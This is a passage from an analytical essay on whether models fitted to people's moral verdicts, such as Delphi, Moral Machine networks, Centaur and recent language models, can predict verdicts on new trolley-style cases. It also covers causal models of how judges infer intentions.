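The experimenter changed the description of an emergency, but we are asking about the effect of the emergency itself. A description affects the verdict through reading and imagination, whereas a real emergency would affect it through noise, fear and lack of time. Rewording the vignette, changing the numbers or telling readers to imagine that they are terrified would still only change the text. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem is not the obstacle here, because both effects belong to the level of intervening.

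We can infer a bystander's judgement from a reader's if we assume that readers picture the case much as a bystander would see it and judge it by the same process. This may sometimes be true. A person with a firm, simple principle against using people might apply it equally when reading about the case on a phone and when standing on the bridge. But in the quiz experiment by Colman and colleagues, real and hypothetical scenarios drew different judgements. This suggests that the assumption fails for at least some mild harms, and nobody can measure how badly it fails when lives are at stake.

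None of this counts against a learned model meant only to predict the verdicts people give on vignettes. Setting the description is the right intervention for that purpose.

### Would the same people approve of both?

Even experiments on described cases can leave a lot open about individual people. In another invented study, each reader judges one randomly assigned vignette. Half of those who read the switch case approve of diverting the trolley, and so do half of those who read the loop case. This result could come from a steady population, in which the same people would approve in both cases, or from a split population, in which each person would approve in exactly one.

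| What a person would say | Steady population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| Approve in both cases | 50% | 0% |
| Approve in the switch case only | 0% | 50% |
| Approve in the loop case only | 0% | 50% |
| Approve in neither case | 50% | 0% |
| **Approval among readers of the switch case** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Approval among readers of the loop case** | **50%** | **50%** |

Suppose Marta read the loop case and disapproved. If she had read the switch case instead, it is certain that she would have disapproved in the steady population and approved in the split population. Recruiting a million more readers would not show which population she belongs to, because the averages are the same in both. If some people are steady and others are split, the probability that she would have approved could be anything between 0 and 1.

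In both populations, each person has a hidden disposition U, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A verdict of 1 means approval. In the steady population, each person's verdict is U in both the loop and switch cases. In the split population, it is U in the loop case and 1 − U in the switch case. Since 1 − U is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, half of each population approves in each case. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same construction for a patient who took a treatment and died, in an example where a randomised trial finds no effect on survival. They give two models that predict the same results for every possible experiment, but in one the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment caused the death.

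The share of people who approve in both cases is hardest to pin down when the approval rate in each is exactly one half. Awad and colleagues found 81% approval for the switch and 72% for the loop, so between 53% (81 + 72 − 100) and 72% of people must approve in both. Knowing more about the readers also helps narrow the range. If 90% of nurses approve in the switch case and 90% in the loop case, then at least 80% of nurses approve in both. The invented study is so uninformative partly because, by assumption, nothing the researchers recorded about people is related to U.

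We could settle the matter with a modest psychological assumption, that nobody approves of diverting the trolley onto the loop but not onto an ordinary side track. The split population would then be impossible, and the 50% who approve in the loop case would have to be the same people who approve in the switch case. Assumptions of this kind let us move from experiments to counterfactuals. This one is very plausible, since it is hard to see why anyone would hold that pair of views, but we could not have learned from the group averages that it is true.

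Unlike the dead patient, Marta can answer a second question. If the researchers ask every reader about both cases, each reader's two answers will match in the steady population and differ in the split one. A few dozen readers would be enough to tell the populations apart, if judging the first case does not affect the answer to the second.

That condition is hard to check. Suppose the population is split but people like to seem consistent, so each person repeats their first verdict. Half will approve twice and half will disapprove twice, just as in the steady population. Randomizing the order of the cases and comparing average approval won't reveal the problem, because the average is 50% for each case whether it comes first or second.

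Waiting a few weeks between the questions might weaken the influence of the first answer, but it also gives people time to change their minds. How much this matters depends on how strongly earlier cases affect later verdicts, and psychologists have found such order effects in trolley cases. Repeated judgements by the same person are still much more informative than a single judgement from each person, because they rule out the split population unless people's first answers affect their second ones in a particular way.

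### Is it feasible to find a matching model at all?

So far the difficulty has been that too many models fit the recorded verdicts. Van Rooij and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that nobody could feasibly find even one model that responds as humans do by learning from observations of human behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect any number of pairs of situations and human responses, free of errors and sampling bias. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, to search for a program no longer than some limit K. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human cognition is a form of computation and that a suitable program exists.

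The program does not have to be good. Let B be the set of all possible responses and B(s) the set of responses that humans might give in situation s. The program A succeeds if

Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The second is a small margin that may shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If "right" and "wrong" are the only possible responses and humans would give just one of them, the program must be correct slightly more than half the time. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

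The proof is by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which we receive samples of labelled data and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than chance. We are promised that one of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow astronomically as the descriptions get longer. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best one beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise we could conclude that none did. We would then have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

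van Rooij and colleagues infer that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They extend the argument to broad capacities such as language and reasoning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, bring it to bear on models that rate moral vignettes in place of human participants. Since companies trained these models efficiently, the argument goes, there must be inputs on which the models don't respond as people do.

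The main reply is Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The proof assumes a method that works on any data a computer could efficiently generate, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules. A method could exploit this structure and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy adds that, because nothing in the mathematics refers to humans, the same proof would show that computers can't learn to tell dark images from light ones, which they obviously can.

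Guerzhoy is not persuaded by the reply that human behaviour might contain the hard cases after all because a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure. Learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down. If someone deliberately leaves out what the learner needs, failure is guaranteed but uninteresting, since nobody expects a model to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret key. Inductive bias matters too, since some learning methods happen to suit photographs, and others might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible, not to have shown that it is feasible.

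This objection defeats the proof as it stands. To revive it for moral judgement, someone would have to show that people's verdicts have the kind of structure that makes learning hard. That seems unlikely for short, familiar vignettes, because Schröder and colleagues found correlations of at least .97 between people's average ratings and those of several older models. Agreement was much weaker, though, after small wording changes that altered the meaning. Van Rooij and colleagues could accept the high correlations, because they allow that learning may succeed when situations are simple enough.

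Even if the proof were sound, it would concern a different difficulty from the one that Rules A and B illustrate. Dr. Ingenia's program faces new situations from the same source as the old ones, and the difficulty is the time and data needed to find the program. A rule that fits a million switch cases is easy to find, and an unlimited computer could list every such rule, including both A and B. Bareinboim and colleagues make a similar point about their three levels, that no amount of computing time or lower-level data can replace missing knowledge at a higher level.

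## How well do models trained on people's verdicts predict new ones?

Researchers usually test a learned model by holding some recorded cases out of training and checking how well the model predicts people's verdicts on them. A model that had only memorised its training data would do badly on these held-out cases. But researchers normally pick them at random from the same collection, so they resemble the training cases. If people follow Rule B, a model that has learned Rule A will still score perfectly on held-out switch cases. How much we can infer from a good score about a new case therefore depends on what the collection contains.

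### Three collections of verdicts

The largest collection of verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) puts it at roughly 40 million decisions by people in over 200 countries. In each dilemma, a car must stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups combine twenty kinds of character, including a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally.

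Visitors have to choose one of the two outcomes and, as in the trolley survey by Awad and colleagues, can't answer that both are permissible. They aren't facing a real crash, so none of their 40 million choices is an on-the-spot response.

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). One of its five parts asks for common-sense verdicts on everyday situations. The others ask for judgements in line with justice, deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results), virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Jiang and colleagues describe the common-sense cases they took from ETHICS as unambiguous. Using unambiguous cases makes scoring easier, but it excludes cases like the footbridge, on which respondents are evenly divided.

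The third collection is the Commonsense Norm Bank, the 1.7 million judgements behind Delphi. About 1.5 million come from a dataset of everyday social norms called Social Chemistry, and the rest from ETHICS and two other collections. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on Delphi, explains that the Norm Bank uses the original crowdworkers' judgements unchanged.

However, crowdworkers made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because Jiang and colleagues multiplied the examples by turning statements into questions, attaching background stories to acts and varying the punctuation. They also reversed some judgements. For instance, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the statement that it is rude to do so, with "no, it is kind" as the right answer.

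### Delphi on familiar and unfamiliar cases

Delphi was 92.8% accurate on held-out cases, according to the 2025 paper. GPT-4 scored 79.5%, though that comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 held-out examples and asked three crowdworkers whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, taking the majority view. This test is slightly lenient, because an answer can be plausible without being the one a particular person would have given.

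Most of the held-out cases seem to have been easy. With only a thousandth of the training data, about 1,700 examples, Delphi reached 86.9% on an automatic version of the test. Training on all the data raised this to 93.2%. Delphi's underlying language model had learned a great deal about ordinary life before it saw any of the Norm Bank, and it needed little more to tell helping a friend from helping a friend spread fake news.

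Jiang and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. They wrote 259 cases by adding context to simple acts. For example, ignoring a phone call became ignoring a call from the boss, then ignoring the boss's call during working hours. Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by a similar amount. This is good evidence about counterfactuals in the second sense (how a verdict would change if the description changed) for everyday acts with everyday complications.

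Delphi did much worse when people typed in more unusual situations. It called genocide wrong but said that committing genocide "if it creates jobs" was okay. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats another example from the Delphi researchers, in which torturing a cat "in secret" was cruel but doing so "if others don't see it" was okay. These two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so no coherent moral view could explain the different verdicts.

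Jiang and colleagues traced some of these failures to gaps in the Norm Bank, which contains few cases where someone does harm for a larger benefit. Trolley problems are cases of this type, so the 92.8% is a poor guide to how Delphi would do on them. The researchers tried to fix the failures by retraining Delphi on corrected answers to 78,131 queries from its public website, and by building a hybrid version that checks Delphi's outputs against rules such as "do not kill". The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on a set of difficult queries from the website and 2% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

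*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses an argument, based on the Condorcet jury theorem, that a high score could also be evidence that Delphi's verdicts are correct. If each of many independent judges is right more often than not, their majority is more reliable than any one of them. A model that accurately predicted majority opinion on easy cases might then be a fairly good guide to the correct verdicts on them. But Delphi's crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans who probably share many blind spots, so they are not fully independent. The argument also doesn't support trusting the majority on trolley dilemmas, where we have little reason to think that the typical person is more often right than wrong.

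### Using a neural network to find missing principles

People disagree about Moral Machine dilemmas, which makes it hard to know what a good score would be. If 60% of visitors save the girl and 40% save the old man, a model that gives one answer per dilemma can't predict more than 60% of their choices. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that predicting the majority choice in each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time. That figure is slightly too high because the majorities were calculated from the same choices being predicted.

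They then built a simple model in which every character has a value, and certain principles add to or subtract from the value of saving a side:

value of a side = Σ (value of each kind of character × number present) + Σ (weight of each principle that applies)

The first version had two principles. One penalised a side if the car would have to swerve to save it, and the other penalised a side that was crossing illegally. A standard formula turns the two values into a probability:

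P(save left) = e^(value of left) / [e^(value of left) + e^(value of right)]

When the sides have equal value, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the left side's advantage grows.

Agrawal and colleagues used 15.2 million choices between groups of pedestrians. They fitted their simple model, which has 22 adjustable numbers, to 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the other 20%, where it predicted 75.6% of choices correctly. They also trained a neural network with over 3,000 adjustable numbers. It had the same information about each dilemma but could combine it in almost any way, and it predicted 76.8% correctly. So the simple model was missing something systematic, though it affected only about one choice in eighty. In an earlier paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the same researchers found that the network overtook the simple models only with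 more than about 100,000 choices, so an ordinary laboratory experiment would have been too small to reveal the gap.

To find out what is missing from a model, a psychologist would normally look at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. This works badly in a very large dataset. Let f be the true tendency to choose one side in a dilemma, g the simple model's prediction and y the recorded data, which equal f plus random noise with variance σ². Then

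average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

Only the first term on the right is due to the model. With enough dilemmas, the largest errors will mostly be noise. In the dilemma with the largest error, 99.4% of 649 participants had apparently let the car kill four people to spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. Chance could not produce such a figure from 649 independent people, so either the answers were probably recorded wrongly or one visitor answered many times.

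Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network instead of the data. The network had learned from all the similar dilemmas together, and it predicted that 16.8% would kill the four people. It makes errors of its own, so if its prediction is n, the comparison gives

average of (n − g)² = average of [(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²]

The network is the better guide when the last two terms average less than σ², that is, when it adds less error than it removes. Agrawal and colleagues call the procedure scientific regret minimisation because it focuses on mistakes that a better model would have avoided.

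The two models' predictions differed most when the choice was between people and animals. In one example from the earlier paper, a car will hit a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally unless it swerves into a cat that is crossing legally. The simple model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between her and the cat. The network predicted 80%, and the true figure was 78%. The researchers added a principle that humans take priority over animals, then others for age, sex, fitness and combinations of these. After four rounds, the simple model matched the network's 76.8%, and its principles and their weights were still easy to read.

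This process turned up three effects that the researchers had not built in:

- People do not fully extend the priority of humans over animals to criminals.
- People excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. If a woman joins a girl on one side and another woman joins an old man or woman on the other, the two additions should cancel out in a model that adds up values. They did, unless the girl's side was crossing illegally, in which case people became less willing to save it.
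- When there is no crossing signal, people give the benefit of the doubt unequally. They tended to favour women over men and athletes over large people. If the car was heading for the favoured person, they treated the missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal crossing. If it was heading for the other person, they treated it almost as illegal crossing.

Agrawal and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, then tested these effects on about 2,000 new participants. Participants saved criminals from dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people, and all 18 comparisons were significant. For the children, three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. All eight predictions about the missing signal were confirmed.

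I find it hard to imagine stronger evidence that a model fitted to verdicts can reveal something true about how people judge.

But the held-out dilemmas were new combinations of elements from the training dilemmas. The network has twenty inputs for the characters on each side, one for the car's position and one for the crossing signal, 42 in all, so the footbridge case cannot be entered.

The method also treats a dilemma as suspect if its verdicts differ sharply from those on similar dilemmas. This is surely right for the 99.4% figure. But people's verdicts on the footbridge case also differ sharply from those on a similar case, and a network that had seen only a few examples like it might miss a real exception and predict verdicts too close to those on similar dilemmas.

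Removing noise from verdicts also does not make them reflective. A perfect version of the network would predict that people save athletes ahead of large people, a preference many of them would presumably disown if it were pointed out. A model that left out this preference would predict vignette verdicts less well. It might predict reflective verdicts better, but the Moral Machine data cannot test this because participants were never asked to reconsider.

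### Changing a few words

Unlike a network with 42 inputs, a language model accepts any case that somebody can describe. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They used it as the reference model for scientific regret minimisation in a study of decision-making. They say Centaur can predict behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language", which would include the footbridge vignette.

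Early results for moral vignettes were strong. Schröder and colleagues report that in 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of .95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming somebody.

Schröder and colleagues found similarly high correlations when they put 30 of these scenarios to four models. But people had rated nearly all 30 acts as clearly good or clearly bad, with averages around +3 or −3 on a scale from −4 to +4. Ratings of +4 for every act people rated as good and −4 for every act they rated as bad would correlate at .99 with the published averages. A model could therefore correlate almost perfectly with people's ratings on these items just by telling good acts from bad ones, without judging how good or bad each was.

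The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario so that its meaning changed a great deal. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions, and put the same questions to the models. Two of the pairs show what happened:

| Act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut during a marathon in order to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
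| Running on the course during a marathon in order to win | +1.22 | −3.90 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | +3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | +3.81 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon to win as almost the worst thing a person can do. Across the 30 pairs of original and reworded items, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. On the reworded items, the correlation with people's ratings fell to .46 for GPT-3.5, .53 for GPT-4o-mini, .61 for Centaur and .64 for Llama. Binz and colleagues had made Centaur by training Llama further on millions of human responses, but this made no visible difference to the correlation.

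Some of the reworded items are bizarre. In one, a person closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and in another, someone removes pepperoni pizza from a dead body. A model that misjudges the mosquito case may not have made a moral mistake, but other items, such as the marathon and the prisoners, are not bizarre. People disagreed more about the new items than about the originals, but this does not explain the low correlations, because nearly 200 people rated each version, which makes the averages accurate to within a few tenths of a point.

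People may have relied on familiar wording too. They gave a positive rating, +1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", perhaps because some of them skimmed it and assumed he was being helped across.

The evidence is stronger against some models than others. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and reworded items correlated at .99, compared with .54 for people, which suggests the rewording had little effect on the model's ratings. Centaur's correlated at .83, and Schröder and colleagues found no significant difference between this and the human figure after correcting for the number of tests. In a separate test, however, Centaur's ratings shifted in a different pattern from people's. The researchers also designed the items to expose a weakness, so .46 to .64 is not an estimate of how well these models would do on new cases in general.

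All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the best current ones probably no longer condemn people for running marathons. But newer models still have a subtler version of the problem. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares newer models, including the Claude 4.5 series, with people on a set of basic scenarios, and then on how far their preferences shift when the context changes in one of three ways. The two kinds of agreement were partly independent, so a model that matched people well on the basic scenarios did not necessarily shift where they did. The stronger models were also overconfident. On a measure of how often answers fell near the boundary between two options, people scored 0.6, while the Claude 4.5 and GPT series scored 0.2 or less.

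The second kind of agreement is the important one for getting a verdict on the footbridge, because the footbridge vignette is a switch vignette with a few details changed. But it is also among the most discussed cases in philosophy, so a language model may get it right because its training data included discussions of it. A better test would be a dilemma with an equally important change that nobody has written about.

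### The same verdict with different motives

A model might also agree with people about an act but differ from them about why the person did it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested this with a story about a doctor who knows of fraudulent billing. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had already rated the doctor's moral character on a six-point scale. They had also rated how far the doctor acted from duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility. Wu and Dreher collected the same ratings from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

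The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of the doctor's character. In the comparison with the smaller group, the correlations were between .90 and .95, although each was calculated from only four averages, one for each thing the doctor might do. The smallest model, a version of Llama, had a correlation of .92 even though it rated the silent doctor and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08).

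The models matched people less well on motives. People saw more duty in the act when the doctor reported the fraud than when the doctor stayed silent, and every model's rating of duty also rose. But people's ratings of the doctor's wish to help others barely changed (−0.01), while the models' ratings rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility in a doctor who reported (+0.66), while the models' hostility ratings changed only slightly, some up and some down.

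This could lead to wrong predictions when a new case changes the motive but not the act. Suppose a second doctor reports the same fraud to ruin a rival. People who saw more hostility gave somewhat lower character ratings, but this relationship was weaker or absent in four of the five models. Most of the models might therefore rate the second doctor's character too highly. The difference may be small, since the relationship was not strong in people either. Wu and Dreher also caution that ratings of motive and character given together can't show that the perceived motive caused the judgement of character.

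*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of human annotators in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88.1%). But when asked for the moral grounds of their verdicts, the models and the annotators cited them in different proportions. The stated grounds may not be what produced the verdicts, for models or for people. If they reflect even part of what did, though, the models and the annotators are like Rules A and B and could disagree on a new case.

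### Telling the same story differently

A good model of human verdicts should respond to changes that matter to people and ignore those that don't. Schröder and colleagues tested the first requirement, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) mostly tested the second. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in each post and then in altered versions of it.

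The models changed 7.5% of their verdicts after alterations that should not matter, such as a change in the weather or an extra irrelevant sentence. They changed 8.3% on average when they judged the same text again, so the irrelevant details had no detectable effect.

Retelling the story from another point of view had a much larger effect. Rewriting it in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and keeping it in the first person but removing the forum's usual phrasing changed 21.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 altered stories of all types and agreed that every one preserved the original conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore hold that these alterations should not affect the verdict. That is mostly fair, but a careful reader might trust a neutral report more than an account from someone with a stake in the answer, and could reasonably judge the two a little differently.

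Other alterations added remarks that might be relevant. If a narrator admits to having reacted the same way before, that is new evidence, and a reader may be right to blame them more. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. This isn't clearly a mistake, because his certainty might be evidence of how he treated her. Such remarks changed 10.8% of verdicts, far fewer than changing the point of view did.

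Changing the instructions affected verdicts as much as changing the story did. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on the unaltered posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to set up a model, changed 22.5%. Neither change added any information about who did what.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found that 19.4% of verdicts changed with the instructions. The models that showed their reasoning were less consistent on the stories where they did more checking, probably because those stories were harder. A verdict that depends on where the instructions appear can hardly be what anyone would conclude with full information and careful thought, though stability would not prove that a verdict was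 reflective, since a prejudice can also be stable.

These percentages compare each model with itself. They show that a single match between a model's output and a human verdict may depend on how someone asked the question. They don't show that the models are less stable than human judges, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give the altered stories to people, who are also sensitive to wording and order. The models they tested are also no longer current.

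The most drastic change was to show the models a post with no instructions. They then tended to offer sympathy and practical advice, and the share of responses that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2% across the full sample. Some of this drop may come from the difficulty of classifying free-form advice, since two human annotators agreed on the category only 66% of the time. Still, if a model blames the narrator when asked for a verdict and comforts them otherwise, we would have to decide which answer to compare with people's.

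Unlike trolley vignettes, the forum posts describe things that their authors say really happened. But the people who comment are still only reading about them. If a model predicted every comment under the post about the tea, we would learn what strangers think of the boyfriend's account, but not what a friend sitting in the kitchen would have thought of him at the time.

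## Does modelling causes and intentions give the right verdict in a new case?

The systems in the last section mostly learned which descriptions go with which verdicts. The modeller in the 2015 forum argument wanted a causal model that represents the mechanisms behind people's verdicts, and claimed that such a model gets counterfactuals right by design. Psychologists have built several models of this kind, some for trolley cases, so we can check the claim.

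"Causal model" could mean a model of the scene or a model of the judge. A model of the scene describes who does what and what happens as a result. On the footbridge, the push puts the man in the trolley's path, his body stops it, and the five survive. A model of the judge describes what Marta notices when she reads the vignette, what she infers from it, and how this leads to her verdict. An engineer could model the scene perfectly without knowing what verdict Marta would give.

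The Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, shows that a person's attitude does not fully determine whether others judge his action intentional. A chief executive approves a programme to increase profits. He knows it will affect the environment and says he doesn't care. If the programme harms the environment, people say he harmed it intentionally, but if it helps the environment, they say he did not help it intentionally. His attitude is the same in both scenes, so the difference must come from the people judging him.

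Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes down a causal model of the judge that is meant to cover this effect. It formalises a theory by the psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators, on which people understand every moral situation as an agent harming a vulnerable victim. The basic version has two main equations, each with a background term for whatever else affects the judge:

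suffering = f(victim's perceived vulnerability, perceived causality of the harm, background)

wrongness = g(agent's perceived intentionality, suffering, background)

If the "victim" is a rock, its vulnerability is zero, and so is the wrongness of the act. But the equations can't produce the Knobe effect, because the outcome has no influence on the perceived intention in them. Varshney therefore adds an arrow from suffering to intentionality. Another added link represents people's tendency to see a powerful agent as less vulnerable. Varshney concludes that these links make the model non-causal, since we can no longer set the perceived intention and keep everything else unchanged.

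A modeller could fix this by using one variable for what Marta thinks of the executive before she learns the outcome and another for what she thinks afterwards, so that all the arrows run forwards in time. But someone who had thought only about the scene would not have known to add the second variable. Varshney offers no new data and does not argue that Gray's theory is true, so the equations are best read as a statement of what the theory implies.

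The claim that causal models are right by design holds only if the model is a model of the judge, and its variables and mechanisms are the ones the judge actually uses.

### A grammar of means and side effects

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, developed one of the best-known models of the judge. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had compared our sense of justice to a speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. English speakers can tell that a sentence they have never heard is ungrammatical, often without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail proposed that people judge acts in much the same way. They unconsciously work out an act's structure, including which effects are means to the agent's goal and which are side effects, and then apply rules to that structure.

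*Are Trolley Dilemma Judgement Mechanisms Evolutionary Adaptations?* (Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili, 2018) discusses three principles that seem to lie behind people's answers to trolley cases. People think it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, worse to cause it as a means to an end than as a side effect, and worse to cause it up close with their own physical force than from a distance. In the strong form of the theory, such principles are universal and innate, which is what the linguist Noam Chomsky believes about some principles of grammar.

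If this is right, it explains how people can judge cases they have never come across, and a model with the same grammar should be able to judge them too. The survey of 42 countries by Awad and colleagues gives the theory some support, because the three cases came out in the same order in every one.

The same survey also gives reason to doubt the strong form, because the percentages differed so much between countries such as the United States and Japan. A single innate rule against harming people as a means doesn't explain that difference, or why most respondents accepted such harm in the loop case. Defenders can reply that people share the principles but each culture weights them differently, as languages share some principles and differ in others. That is reasonable, but it makes the grammar much less useful for prediction, because two people with the same principles and different weights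 can disagree about the footbridge, and we would have to learn the weights from their verdicts.

### How to tell what somebody intended

To use the distinction between means and side effects in a model, we need a procedure for drawing it. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) proposes one that a computer can carry out. It starts with an influence diagram, a map of a decision with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, state nodes for what happens, and utility nodes for how much the agent cares about what happens. In the switch case, the choice to throw the switch determines which track the trolley takes, which determines whom it hits and so who dies. Saving the five is worth 5 to the agent, and the death of the one is worth −1.

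The computer first finds the agent's best plan, the one with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of a plan = Σ (probability of each outcome under the plan × utility of that outcome)

Every action also carries a small penalty, so the agent acts only when it has a reason. In the switch case, the best plan is to throw the switch.

The computer next identifies the foreseen outcome, which is the possible outcome of the plan with the highest product of probability and utility. This prediction is slightly optimistic and includes no backup plans. In the switch case nothing is uncertain, so the agent foresees that the trolley will take the side track, the one person will die and the five will live.

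The last step separates what the agent intends from what the agent merely foresees. The computer removes part of the foreseen outcome from the diagram and works out the best plan again. If the best plan changes, the agent intended that part. (If removing several parts together would change the plan, only the smallest such set counts.)

| Case | Part removed | Best plan without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
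| Switch | The death of the one | Still throw the switch | Side effect |
| Switch | The survival of the five | Leave the switch alone | Intended |
| Loop | The trolley hitting the one | Leave the switch alone | Intended |
| Loop | The death of the one | Still throw the switch | Side effect |

In the loop case, throwing the switch would achieve nothing if the trolley did not hit the man, because it would come round and kill the five. But if the trolley hit the man and he survived, his body would still stop it. The agent therefore intends the man to be hit but does not intend his death. Thomson's 1985 test for using somebody is similar, except that she imagined the whole person vanishing. Removing single events, such as the hit or the death, allows finer distinctions.

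These distinctions depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave "hit" and "killed" separate nodes. If they had used a single node for the trolley hitting and killing the man, removing the death would also have removed the collision, and the model would have classed the agent in the loop case as intending a death, even though the case itself was unchanged.

The procedure applies to whole plans, which matters in a case the researchers invented. A trolley is heading for one person. The agent can divert it onto a side track with five people on it, then throw a second switch to send it onto an empty track. Judged alone, the first throw looks terrible because it sends the trolley towards five people instead of one, but the whole plan saves everyone. The model counts the second throw as part of the agent's intention. The researchers expected people to find the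 first throw permissible, but they left the experiment for later.

### From intentions to verdicts

An observer usually has to guess what the agent wants. Suppose Hank diverts a trolley from one stranger to two. Someone who valued all lives equally would have little reason to do that, so we may suspect that he wanted to kill the two. If the one were his brother instead, he may only have wanted to save him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled this reasoning with Bayes' rule. The computer draws many possible Hanks at random, who differ in what they want and in whether they follow a norm of putting loved ones first. It works out what each would do and keeps those who would have acted as the real Hank did. The share of these who intended harm is the model's estimate of the probability that the real Hank did.

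The probability that somebody will find the act permissible is then

permissibility = w × F(1 − probability that the agent intended harm) + (1 − w) × G(lives saved − lives lost)

F and G are S-shaped curves that turn their inputs into numbers between 0 and 1. The weight w, which sets how much intention matters compared with lives, was 0.8.

To test the model, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants read about Hank throwing the switch in 11 versions of the switch case. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or Hank's brother. They said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. They also placed him on a scale from believing that all lives should count equally to believing that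 only loved ones' lives should count.

Participants approved more when Hank saved more lives and ended fewer. They approved less if he killed his brother than if he killed a stranger to save the same number. Saving his brother became less acceptable to them as the number of people he sacrificed grew. The full model's predictions correlated with the participants' average answers at .97, and a version with fewer adjustable parameters reached .95.

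The researchers also plotted the predictions of a model that used only intention and one that used only lives, but reported a correlation only for the full model. The lives-only model gives the same answer whether the person on the side track is a stranger or Hank's brother, but participants' answers differed. The intention-only model can distinguish these cases because the victim's identity affects what we infer about Hank. It is less clear how much the full model gains by also counting lives.

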